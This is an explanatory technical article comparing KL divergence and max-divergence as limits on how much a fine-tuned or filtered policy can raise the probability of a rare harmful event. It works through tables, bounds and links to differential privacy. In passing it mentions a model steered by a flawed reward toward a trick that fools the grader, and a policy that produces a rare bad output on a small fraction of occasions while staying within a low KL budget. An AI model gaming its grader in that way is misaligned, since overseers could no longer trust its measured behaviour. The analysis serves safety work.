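# Max-divergence and KL divergence as limits on how much a policy can raise the probability of a rare event

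## Average and worst-case departure from a reference policy

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and max-divergence measure how far one probability distribution departs from another. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome, and max-divergence is the largest value of that logarithm. Machine learning engineers limit one or the other to keep an AI system close to a version whose behavior they know and more or less trust. Which one they limit matters much more for very rare behavior than for behavior that is already common.

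### Policies, events and steering

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing what to do. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The simplest way to apply it to a language model is to treat a whole response as a single choice. The policy is then a probability distribution over the possible responses, or outputs, to a prompt, and P(y) is the probability of output y. The model builds y from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for P(y), which is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can therefore calculate P(y) for a given y, but there are far too many possible outputs to calculate it for all of them.

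The reference policy, Q, is the trusted or familiar distribution used as the starting point. In fine-tuning, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a reference that predicts what trusted humans would do, and He and colleagues use a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The steered policy, P, is the distribution that results from training, selection or filtering.

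An event E is a set of outputs, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members. One of Cohen and colleagues' examples is the set of all histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) considers the event that an output is substantially similar to a particular copyrighted work. Events are defined as sets because harm is rarely limited to one exact string. An email to the White House can be worded in many ways, each with negligible probability, so the relevant quantity is their combined probability. Let q = Q(E) and p = P(E).

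Steering a policy toward E means making p larger than q. The term implies no judgment about E or about anyone's intentions. Training on mathematics problems steers a model toward correct answers, and training against a flawed reward may steer it toward a trick that fools the grader. A divergence treats the two alike because its formula contains only probabilities. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, recall an earlier result for a broad family of divergences that includes KL. For each divergence in the family, the highest probability E can reach depends only on q and the budget, which is the upper limit on the divergence from the reference. The number of outputs in E and their content make no further difference.

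Developers of language models set such limits at two points. During fine-tuning, they often subtract the KL divergence, multiplied by a chosen number β, from the reward. This KL penalty discourages divergence, whereas a KL constraint would cap it, but the purpose is the same. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, already described the penalty as widely used. Practice has since become less uniform. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, report that β = 0, meaning no penalty, is common for tasks with checkable answers, while the penalty has attracted most interest for tasks without them, where a model can more easily exploit the reward. Some large-scale training recipes also use the penalty. The second point is after training, when a rule governs which outputs get through. He et al. blend the token probabilities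 of a capable model and a safe one so that the total KL from the safe model stays within a set limit, and they show that a max-divergence version also works. The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws candidates from several models, accepts each with a chance that depends on a ratio of the models' probabilities, and abstains if it accepts none within a fixed number of rounds.

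### The average and the maximum

The likelihood ratio of an output is P(y)/Q(y), the number of times more likely the steered policy makes it. A ratio of 1 means no change. The logarithm of the ratio is positive where P has raised the output's probability and negative where P has lowered it. The two divergences are then

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

D∞(P||Q) = max log [P(y)/Q(y)]

where the sum and the maximum run over all outputs that P can produce. The weights in the average are P's own probabilities, so KL(P||Q) is the log ratio that someone sampling from the steered policy would see on average. If P can produce something that Q rules out altogether, both quantities are infinite.

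Take an assistant that answers a customer's email and, to keep the arithmetic short, suppose it has only four possible outputs. With natural logarithms:

| Output | Q(y) | P(y) | P(y)/Q(y) | log ratio | P(y) × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants the request | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.1094 |
| Asks for details | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.833 | −0.182 | −0.0456 |
| Declines | 0.199999 | 0.149 | 0.745 | −0.294 | −0.0439 |
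| Leaks a card number | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.0069 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of about 0.027. The largest entry in the column before it is the max-divergence, 6.908.

Suppose the leak's probability returns to one in a million, the freed probability goes to "declines", and the first two rows stay the same. The KL divergence falls only from 0.027 to 0.021, while the max-divergence falls from 6.908 to 0.182, the figure for the first row. The thousandfold increase in the leak's probability therefore accounts for 0.006 of the KL divergence and nearly all of the max-divergence.

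The leak contributes little to the average because it is weighted by its new probability, which is still only 0.001, and because the logarithm reduces a ratio of a thousand to about 7. Even if the reference Q had given the leak one chance in a trillion, making the ratio a billion, its entry in the last column would have grown only to 0.021.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that exact KL can't be computed for a real language model because there are too many possible sequences, so training code estimates it from outputs sampled from P. Sampling estimates an average fairly well but a maximum poorly. A thousand outputs sampled from the table's P would miss the leak about 37% of the time. The KL estimate would then still be roughly right, but the largest ratio in the sample would be 1.2.

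Both measures are Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α called the order. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives a systematic account of the family. KL divergence has order 1 and max-divergence has order ∞. For any fixed pair of distributions, the divergence never decreases as the order increases, so KL(P||Q) ≤ D∞(P||Q). Any upper limit on the max-divergence is therefore also an upper limit on the KL divergence. The converse is false, and the table gives a counterexample.

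Max-divergence has several names, including "maximum KL divergence" in Vyas and colleagues and "worst-case regret" in work on data compression. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), a paper on the theory of data privacy, defines it with a maximum over sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes. For distributions like these the two definitions agree, because the probability ratio for a set can't exceed the largest ratio among its members. Max-divergence therefore limits how much a policy can raise the probability of any event, even one made up of many outcomes.

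### Units and direction

Natural logarithms give divergences in nats, and base-2 logarithms give them in bits. One bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so budgets need to be in the same unit before they are compared. A max-divergence of one nat permits a ratio of up to e, about 2.72, while one bit permits a ratio of up to 2. Vyas and colleagues use bits, so a budget of k in their paper allows ratios up to 2^k.

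Cohen and colleagues interpret KL divergence as a measure of evidence. Suppose an observer is trying to tell whether P or Q is generating the outputs, and it is P. The KL divergence is the amount of evidence for P that the observer should expect from each output. If it is one nat, each output raises the log odds in favor of P by one on average. A max-divergence of one nat is a much stronger limit, because it means that no output can multiply the odds in favor of P by more than e.

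KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(Q||P) averages log [Q(y)/P(y)], weighted by the reference's probabilities. For the table it is about 0.022 nats, compared with 0.027 for KL(P||Q). The leak contributes only −0.000007 nats to it, because the reference gives the leak a probability of one in a million. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) distinguishes the two versions by what they discourage. KL(P||Q) penalizes putting probability on actions that were rare under the reference. KL(Q||P), the version used in the reinforcement learning algorithm Trust Region Policy Optimization, penalizes dropping actions that the reference used to take. An assistant that stopped declining requests altogether would have an infinite KL(Q||P) but a finite KL(P||Q).

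The usual names for the two directions conflict. Shah and colleagues call KL(P||Q) the "reverse" KL, while Russo calls it "forward", so it is safer to write out the arguments. Language model training mostly uses KL(P||Q), and there is some evidence for this choice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions in training a small model for mathematics and found that KL(P||Q) worked better.

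KL divergences also can't be added like distances. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a trusted policy never takes a certain action, while a base policy and a proposed policy both take it with the same tiny probability. The proposed policy has zero KL from the base, and the trusted policy has very little KL from the base, yet the KL of the proposed policy from the trusted one is infinite.

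### A one-in-a-million event under a budget of one nat

Suppose an event E has probability q = 0.000001 under the reference policy, and the divergence budget is one nat. How large can E's probability p become under the new policy?

With a KL limit of one nat, p can reach about 9.5%, so E may occur in nearly one output out of ten. With a max-divergence limit of one nat, p can reach about 2.7 in a million, or one output in about 368,000. The first ceiling is roughly 35,000 times the second. This contradicts a common intuition that a limit on KL must keep p tiny. The reasoning, which Cohen and colleagues state before questioning how far one can rely on it, is that the KL is high if the steered policy readily does what the reference almost never does, so a limit on KL should keep very bad and unlikely outcomes very unlikely.

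A limit of one nat on KL(Q||P) would be even looser. KL(Q||P) weights E by q, which is nearly zero, so almost all of the divergence comes from the probability that the other outputs lose. Their contribution is close to −ln(1 − p), which reaches 1 when p is about 63%.

The intuition is correct for total departures from the reference but wrong for partial ones. Van Erven and Harremoës work out the case where P is the reference conditional on an event, which here means a policy that always produces E and otherwise keeps Q's proportions. Every Rényi divergence then equals −ln q. For a one-in-a-million event that is 13.8 nats, far over a budget of one nat on either measure. A policy that behaves this way on a random one in a hundred occasions, and otherwise follows the reference, makes E ten thousand times more likely than the reference does. Its max-divergence is still 9.2 nats, but its KL divergence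 is only 0.08 nats, about a twelfth of the budget.

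## How far a KL budget lets a rare event rise

Policies within a KL budget of K nats can give the rare event E different probabilities p. The 9.5% for a one-in-a-million event under a one-nat budget is the highest such p. Distributionally robust optimization is the study of such worst cases, with the aim of finding decisions that still work when the true probabilities differ from the assumed ones. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the search for the worst allowed distribution "nature's subproblem". For a single event and a KL budget, this subproblem has a short, exact solution.

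### Reducing a policy to two outcomes

Suppose an observer records only whether each output belongs to E. The reference policy then behaves like a biased coin that lands on E with probability q, and the steered policy like one that lands on E with probability p. The KL divergence between the two coins is

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

with natural logarithms. This can't exceed the KL divergence between the full policies. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive it from the data-processing inequality, a general result that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart.

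The case of two outcomes also has a direct proof. Let P(y|E) be the probability of output y given that the steered policy has produced something in E. For any y in E, P(y) = p × P(y|E) and Q(y) = q × Q(y|E), so

log[P(y)/Q(y)] = log(p/q) + log[P(y|E)/Q(y|E)]

The same holds outside E, with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. Averaging over outputs drawn from P gives

KL(P||Q) = kl(p, q) + p × (KL within E) + (1 − p) × (KL outside E)

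The last two terms measure how much P changes the relative proportions of outputs within E and, separately, of those outside it. Neither term can be negative, because KL divergence is never negative. This gives the bound kl(p, q) ≤ KL(P||Q) ≤ K.

In the earlier example of an assistant answering email, the two-outcome divergence for the leak accounts for only 0.006 of the policy's 0.027 nats of KL divergence. The rest comes from changes in the relative proportions of the three ordinary replies, which did not make the leak more likely.

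For a fixed q, kl(p, q) is zero at p = q and increases as p rises toward 1. The bound therefore allows p to rise from q only until kl(p, q) = K. This largest allowed p has no elementary formula, but a computer can easily find it by trial and error.

### The policy that reaches the bound

The decomposition above shows that a policy can reach this bound. Its last two terms vanish when the steered policy keeps the reference's proportions within E and outside E. Such a policy multiplies the probability of every output in E by p/q and that of every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − q), and its KL divergence from the reference is exactly kl(p, q).

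Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, derive the same form of worst case differently, by solving an optimization problem. If E has probability q = 0.000001 and the KL budget is one nat, the worst case multiplies the probability of each output in E by about 95,000 and that of every other output by about 0.905.

This is also the policy that produces E on a random fraction of occasions and otherwise follows the reference. When that fraction is 1%, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.08 nats. At about 9.5%, the divergence reaches the one-nat budget.

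*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) shows that the two-outcome comparison gives the tightest possible bound on P(E) that uses only Q(E) and a divergence of this type. A tighter bound would need more information, such as what the training reward favors or a limit on a different divergence.

The ceiling applies to one event at a time, and different events share the same budget. Suppose there are a thousand non-overlapping events, each with a reference probability of one in a million. With a budget of one nat, a policy could raise any one of them to 9.5%, but it couldn't raise them all that far, because their union has a reference probability of one in a thousand and can reach only about 22%.

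### The price of certainty

Setting p = 1 in the two-outcome formula gives log(1/q), the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can produce E every time. For a one-in-a-million event, this is 13.8 nats. Making the event a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats, since log 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

Once the budget reaches this amount, it no longer restricts E. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robust reinforcement learning, where a policy has to do well in the worst environment within a KL budget of a standard model. If the smallest nonzero transition probability in that model is p_min, a budget of log(1/p_min) or more lets the worst environment make any possible next state certain. The problem then reduces to planning for the worst path the model permits, however unlikely.

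The price of certainty also leads to a simple upper bound on p. Expanding the logarithms in kl(p, q) gives

kl(p, q) = p log(1/q) + (1 − p) log[1/(1 − q)] − H(p)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the steered policy's coin, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The middle term is never negative, and H(p) is at most log 2, its value for a fair coin. It follows that

p ≤ (K + log 2)/log(1/q)

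Gerchinovitz and colleagues use this argument to obtain versions of Fano's inequality, a classical limit on how accurately anyone can identify which of several hypotheses is true. In the formula, p is at most the sum of the KL budget and 0.69 nats, divided by the minimum KL divergence needed to make the event certain.

The allowance makes the formula loose for small budgets. For a one-in-a-million event, the formula gives 12.3% under one nat (the exact answer is 9.5%) and 5.7% under 0.1 nats (the exact answer is 1.2%). At five nats the two agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point, because p is about 41% and the coin is nearly fair.

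Liu and colleagues give a more flexible version, which holds for every positive number c:

p ≤ [K + log(1 + q(e^c − 1))]/c

Choosing c = log(1/q) gives almost the simple formula, with log(2 − q) in place of log 2. The best c gives the exact bound, and is about 11.56 for the one-in-a-million event with a KL budget of one nat.

### The bound in numbers

The table gives the exact ceiling on p, found by solving kl(p, q) = K numerically. The ceiling is 100% where K exceeds log(1/q), the KL divergence needed to make the event certain.

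| KL budget K (nats) | q = one in a thousand | q = one in a million | q = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |
| Price of certainty | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats | 20.7 nats |

Even the smallest budget here allows a large relative increase. With 0.01 nats, a one-in-a-million event can become nearly 1,600 times more likely.

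A developer might instead choose the largest tolerable increase and calculate the KL budget that guarantees the event stays within it. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) includes a useful inequality for this, kl(p, q) ≥ p log(p/q) − (p − q). If the event becomes r times more likely, so that p = rq, the right-hand side equals q(r log r − r + 1). For r = e, the increase that one nat of max-divergence permits, the factor in brackets is exactly 1. A KL budget that guarantees the same limit therefore has to be about q nats, or a millionth of a nat for a one-in-a-million event. Limiting that event's probability to one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase, requires a budget of about 0.00036 nats.

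*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) presents a theorem for systems that must keep the chance of failure below some tolerance. Requiring the tolerance to hold for every distribution within a KL budget of the reference is equivalent to requiring a stricter tolerance under the reference alone, which a one-dimensional search can find. To keep E below 1% under a budget of 0.1 nats, its probability under the reference must be less than about 1.7 in ten million. With a budget of one nat, that probability must be less than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

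### Why a much rarer event is hardly safer

If an event's probability under the reference drops from one in a million to one in a billion, the highest probability a policy can give it with a KL budget of one nat drops only from 9.5% to 5.9%.

This is because q enters the bound almost entirely through its logarithm. The thousandfold decrease in q raises the KL divergence needed to make the event certain by half, from 13.8 to 20.7 nats, so a fixed budget allows a somewhat lower maximum probability. To halve the 9.5% ceiling, the event's initial probability would have to be about 75,000 times lower, or roughly one in 75 billion.

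As an event becomes rarer, the ceiling approaches K/log(1/q). Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, obtain this rate for the chance that a quantity such as an insurance loss exceeds a very high threshold. The worst-case probability falls to zero as the threshold rises, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/q). The approximation is still poor when q is one in a billion. With a budget of one nat, it gives 4.8%, while the actual ceiling is 5.9%.

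Blanchet and Murthy examined what this means for risk estimates. In one of their examples, an engineer has 200 years of wind records for New York and needs the wind speed exceeded about once in a thousand years. The engineer has to extrapolate, and may want an estimate that allows for errors in the assumed distribution. If the probability of exceeding x falls exponentially under the reference distribution, the highest probability allowed by a KL budget falls only about as fast as 1/x. A distribution with a tail that heavy has an infinite mean. Shrinking the budget reduces only the constant multiplying 1/x. Blanchet and Murthy describe worst-case analyses that give infinite answers as "neither useful nor interesting", and show that limits on Rényi divergences of order above 1 avoid such extreme tails.

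This also matters for attempts to make an AI system safer by improving its reference policy. Suppose a developer makes the reference a thousand times less likely to do something catastrophic and keeps the same KL budget for later training. If the trained policy stays close to the reference on that behavior, it keeps the full thousandfold reduction. But the KL budget alone guarantees only the much smaller improvement in the table. The actual improvement depends on how the training reward treats the behavior.

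### What a KL budget does guarantee

An event that is impossible under the reference stays impossible, since KL(P||Q) would otherwise be infinite. This guarantee rules out very little for a language model unless some further step removes options, because the usual output layer gives every token a positive probability.

A small budget also gives useful protection for events that are already common. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the change in any event's probability:

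|p − q| ≤ √(K/2)

With a KL budget of 0.01 nats, no probability can change by more than about 7.1 percentage points. Under the exact bound, an event with reference probability 50% can rise to 57%, a relative increase of 14%, and one with reference probability 10% can rise to 14.5%, a relative increase of 45%. A small KL can therefore help a developer check whether a common kind of mistake has become much more common.

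With a KL budget of one nat, Pinsker's inequality allows a probability to change by up to 71 percentage points, which is too loose a limit to be much help. It is also a poor guide to rare events, because it limits the absolute change regardless of how small the original probability q was. For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 0.01 nats, it allows a rise to 7.1%, about 45 times the exact ceiling of 0.16%.

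*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality to the rate at which a judge labels a model's responses unsafe. If the KL divergence averages κ over a set of prompts, the average unsafe rate on those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2). This limit applies only under the conditions in which the KL was measured. The paper's training penalty used a different prompting context from plain chat, so the small KL values logged during training did not bound the change in the plain-chat unsafe rate.

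Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the simple bound holds for averages over prompts, so the average of p is at most (average KL + log 2) / log(1 / average q). This does not bound p on each individual prompt. Suppose E has a probability of one in a million on every prompt and the KL averages 0.1 nats. The steered policy could produce E with certainty on about one prompt in 138 and match the reference on all the others. The average probability of E would be 0.72%, which is within the 1.2% ceiling, but a user who sent one of the affected prompts would get E every time.

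### Two weaker limits

Total variation distance is the largest difference between P(E) and Q(E) over all events E. A total variation budget of δ lets an event's probability rise from q to q + δ, up to a maximum of 1. With δ = 0.01, a one-in-a-million event can rise to just over 1%, and an event that was impossible under the reference can rise to 1%. By Pinsker's inequality, any KL budget implies a total variation budget, but a total variation budget doesn't generally imply a KL budget, because KL can be infinite even when the total variation distance is tiny.

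Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence also removes the protection for impossible events. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two actions. The old policy always takes the first, and the learning algorithm estimates that the second is better. If the new policy takes the second action with probability p, KL(Q||P) is exactly −log(1 − p). A budget of K therefore permits

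p = 1 − e^(−K)

or about 9.5% for 0.1 nats and again 63% for one nat, now for an action the old policy never took. (The paper gives the answer as e^(−K), which is a slip: it would let p approach 1 as the budget shrank to zero.) A budget on KL(P||Q) would keep the second action at zero.

Sarafian and colleagues want to control (p − q)²/q because an algorithm estimates an action's value badly when it has rarely seen that action, so a large shift toward the action can do great harm. They conclude that KL(P||Q) bounds this quantity because a zero probability stays at zero. This protection is much weaker when q is small but positive. With a KL budget of one nat, (p − q)²/q can reach about 9,000 for the one-in-a-million event, and this maximum grows without limit as q shrinks.

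The three limits differ most clearly when q approaches zero and the budget stays fixed. The ceiling under KL(P||Q) goes to zero, although very slowly. The ceiling approaches δ under total variation and 1 − e^(−K) under KL(Q||P).

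## The multiplicative cap from max-divergence and its link to differential privacy

Under a max-divergence budget of ε, the probability of any event can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. This multiplicative cap, P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) for every event E, is equivalent to D∞(P||Q) ≤ ε. For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so a budget of 0.1 nats allows a relative increase of about 10%.

### Proof and ceiling

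Suppose D∞(P||Q) ≤ ε. Then log[P(y)/Q(y)] ≤ ε for every output y that P can produce, which means P(y) ≤ e^ε Q(y). The same inequality holds trivially where P(y) = 0. Adding it up over the outputs in E gives

P(E) = Σ P(y) ≤ e^ε Σ Q(y) = e^ε Q(E)

The converse follows from applying the cap to single-output events. Vyas and colleagues prove the first half this way, and van Erven and Harremoës extend the equivalence to continuous distributions, where a single outcome has probability zero.

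A policy can reach the cap exactly by multiplying the probability of every output in E by e^ε and scaling the others down so that the total stays at 1. This works as long as e^ε q is at most 1. The worst case under a KL budget has the same form, but its multiplier is far larger. The table compares the KL ceilings found earlier with those for max-divergence.

| Budget (nats) | KL, q = one in a million | Max-divergence, q = one in a million | KL, q = one in a billion | Max-divergence, q = one in a billion |
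|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million | 0.08% | 1.01 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.11 in a million | 0.68% | 1.11 in a billion |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.72 in a million | 5.9% | 2.72 in a billion |
| 5 | 41% | 148 in a million | 27% | 148 in a billion |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% | 52% | 22 in a million |

Both limits allow a one-in-a-million event to become certain at a budget of 13.8 nats. Below that, max-divergence is much stricter. One nat of KL allows the event to reach a probability of 9.5%, while max-divergence requires a budget of about 11.5 nats to allow the same. Under max-divergence, a reference policy that makes the event a thousand times less likely also lowers the cap by the full factor of a thousand.

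A developer who will tolerate a hundredfold increase can set ε = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats without knowing q. A KL budget with the same guarantee has to depend on q.

A max-divergence limit also lets a policy raise the probabilities of many rare events at once, without the tradeoff between them that a KL limit imposes. With one nat of max-divergence, a policy could raise each of a thousand separate one-in-a-million events to 2.7 in a million. The probability that at least one occurs would rise from 0.1% to 0.27%, again a factor of e.

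### Unlisted events and later consequences

The proof does not depend on what E contains, so a developer can choose ε before anyone has thought of a particular harm, and the cap will still apply to that harm. KL ceilings also hold for every event, but they are high for rare ones.

The cap also applies to expected costs. For any nonnegative cost f(y), multiplying P(y) ≤ e^ε Q(y) by f(y) and summing over y shows that the expected cost under P is at most e^ε times the expected cost under Q. Suppose a mistake has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference and costs $10 million, for an expected cost of $10. With one nat of max-divergence, the expected cost can rise to about $27, while with one nat of KL it can rise to about $950,000.

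Outputs usually matter because of what happens afterwards, when a recipient acts on an email or a computer runs a piece of code. Let A(z|y) be the probability that output y leads to consequence z. Then

Σ A(z|y) P(y) ≤ e^ε Σ A(z|y) Q(y)

so the same cap applies to z, however long or random the process in between. This is the data-processing inequality again, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for Rényi divergences of every order, KL included.

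The argument requires A to be the same under both policies. If staff check an assistant's emails less carefully because they have heard the new version is better, a bad email becomes more likely to do damage, and the cap on the probability of a bad email no longer limits the probability of damage. The cap also covers only one output at a time, because budgets add up when a user draws several.

### Pure differential privacy

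Privacy researchers have used the same inequality since 2006, when Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy. The US standards agency NIST (2025) now publishes guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees.

The setting is an organization that holds a dataset about many people and wants to publish something calculated from it. Two datasets are neighbors if they differ only in one person's record. A randomized algorithm M satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

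Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Since D and D′ can swap places, one person's data can neither raise nor lower the probability of any set of results by more than a factor of e^ε. The word "pure" distinguishes this condition from weaker versions that add a small exception probability δ to the right-hand side.

Randomized response, a survey method for embarrassing questions, is a small example. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. For either reply, the larger probability is three times the smaller, so the method satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

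A "yes" therefore at most triples the odds that the respondent has the embarrassing trait. An observer who put the probability at 10% would raise it to 25%. The survey is still useful, because the expected share of "yes" replies is 1/4 plus half the true share. If 40% of a large group say "yes", the true share is about 30%.

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) interprets ε-differential privacy in terms of bad outcomes. A person deciding whether to let an organization use her record can label any results as bad. Her decision changes their total probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and she doesn't have to tell the organization which results worry her.

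### A fixed reference in place of a neighboring dataset

Mironov also states that M is ε-differentially private if and only if D∞(M(D)||M(D′)) ≤ ε for every pair of neighboring datasets. To apply this to policies, let P be the distribution of results from one dataset and Q the distribution from the other. The same algebra then applies, the bound still requires no list of bad outcomes, and it still holds after later processing.

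Differential privacy compares every pair of neighboring datasets and treats both members of a pair the same way, so its condition has to be symmetric. A steered policy is instead compared with one fixed reference. If the aim is only to stop events from becoming much more likely than under that reference, a limit on D∞(P||Q) is enough, and the policy can still make any event arbitrarily unlikely.

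*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps the likelihood ratio in this one direction, relative to a safe reference policy. The cap also helps an agent estimate a new policy's expected loss from the safe policy's records. The agent weights each record by its likelihood ratio, and the estimate becomes unreliable when a few records get very large weights. Capping the ratio limits these weights, so the safe policy's data are enough to check whether the new policy stays within the tolerated risk.

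Differentially private training limits how much one record can influence the whole trained model, whereas a cap relative to a reference policy limits the model's outputs on a given prompt. Vyas and colleagues point out that a network whose weights stored the entire training set would completely violate differential privacy, but could still satisfy their output-based copyright standard if it never produced anything close to the protected works.

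This can matter a great deal when a user sends many prompts. Aloni Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can respect such a cap on every prompt and still let a user copy training data word for word. In one case, the user recovers k bits per prompt under a cap of k bits. With a cap of one bit, the reference could guess each bit of a secret at random while the steered policy always gave the correct bit. No answer to any prompt would become more than twice as likely, but a thousand prompts would reveal a thousand bits. Differentially private training is not open to this attack, because everything a user does with the trained model counts as post-processing of a single output.

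The reasonable size of ε differs too. Vyas and colleagues note that leaking even a few bits about a person could be a serious privacy violation, while leaking a few bits of a copyrighted work is unlikely to infringe its copyright. For rare harmful events, a tolerable ε depends on how rare they are under the reference.

### What the second direction adds

A two-sided cap also requires D∞(Q||P) ≤ ε, which means that P(E) ≥ e^(−ε) Q(E) for every event. Applying this to the outputs outside E gives 1 − p ≥ e^(−ε)(1 − q), or

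p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − q)

The second inequality tightens the limit on p for common events. If q is 50% and the budget is one nat, the one-sided cap is 136%, which is no restriction, while the second inequality limits p to about 82%. The second inequality is the tighter of the two whenever q exceeds 1/(1 + e^ε), or about 27% for one nat. For a one-in-a-million event, it alone would let p rise to 63%, so the useful limit comes from the one-sided cap.

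*Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) treats the two-sided limit as a distance, defined as the largest absolute difference between log P and log Q. This distance is the same whether the maximum is taken over single outputs or sets of outputs.

Bounding the second direction is a drawback for safety because it limits how far training can reduce the probability of harmful behavior. With a bound of one nat in both directions, training couldn't reduce a leak's probability from one in a million to below about 0.37 in a million. A filter that blocked the leak completely would make D∞(Q||P) infinite.

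A one-sided cap permits such a reduction but doesn't require it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that draw many outputs, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and choose among the rest by reward. Some unsafe outputs get past the filter. Keeping the final policy close to the filtered reference limits how much selecting by reward can increase their share, but it doesn't remove the share they already had in the reference.

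### From a max-divergence budget to a KL budget

A max-divergence budget is also a KL budget of the same size, because if every log ratio is at most ε, so is their average:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)] ≤ Σ P(y) ε = ε

The bound can't be improved in general, since the two divergences are equal when P is the reference conditional on an event.

A bound on KL divergence, however small, does not bound max-divergence. A policy that produces E with probability K/log(1/q) and otherwise follows the reference has a KL divergence of at most K nats, because KL divergence is convex. Its likelihood ratio in E is at least K/[q log(1/q)], which grows without limit as q shrinks. With K = 0.01 and a one-in-a-billion event, the max-divergence is about 13 nats. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example with continuous distributions in which the KL divergence is about 0.17 nats but every Rényi divergence of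 order above 1 is infinite.

A KL budget does give something close to a cap if the log ratio seldom strays far from its average. Vyas and colleagues prove that P(E) is then at most Q(E) multiplied by the exponential of slightly more than the KL budget, plus the probability δ of a large deviation. This bound is useful for rare events only if δ is tiny. The policy that produces a one-in-a-million event on 1% of occasions has a log ratio of 9.2 on that 1%, so δ would have to be about 1%, as large as the probability being bounded.

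Rényi divergences of intermediate order give intermediate protection. Mironov's inequality for order α is

p ≤ (e^ε q)^((α−1)/α)

With order 10 and a budget of one nat, a one-in-a-million event can become at most 9.8 times as likely, and a one-in-a-billion event at most 20 times as likely. Mironov says such guarantees are harder to apply than pure differential privacy, because someone has to estimate the baseline risk before judging whether the increase is acceptable.

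### Changes in several steps

Max-divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. For any three policies P, Q and R,

D∞(P||R) ≤ D∞(P||Q) + D∞(Q||R)

The inequality holds because P(y)/R(y) is the product of P(y)/Q(y) and Q(y)/R(y), and neither factor can exceed its own maximum. *Ordering states and channels based on positive Bayesian evidence* (2017) proves the same inequality for quantum max-divergence and remarks that it seemed to be missing from the literature, though it is fairly easy to prove.

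A developer who updates a model repeatedly can add up the max-divergences of the updates to bound the total change. Two updates of 0.1 nats each leave the model within 0.2 nats of the original, so a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 1.22 in a million. With KL, one update of 0.1 nats can raise the event's probability to 1.2%, and a second can raise it to 8.7%. The KL divergence from the original is then 0.9 nats, more than four times the sum of the two steps.

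The sum does hold for KL if the link to the original policy is a max-divergence:

KL(P||R) ≤ KL(P||Q) + D∞(Q||R)

If a base model Q is within ε of a trusted policy R in max-divergence, then a policy P trained to stay within K nats of KL from Q also stays within K + ε nats of KL from R. This follows from writing log[P(y)/R(y)] as log[P(y)/Q(y)] + log[Q(y)/R(y)] and averaging under P, since the first term averages to at most K and the second is never more than ε. Mironov gives the corresponding result for Rényi divergences of order above 1.

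### The cost in usefulness

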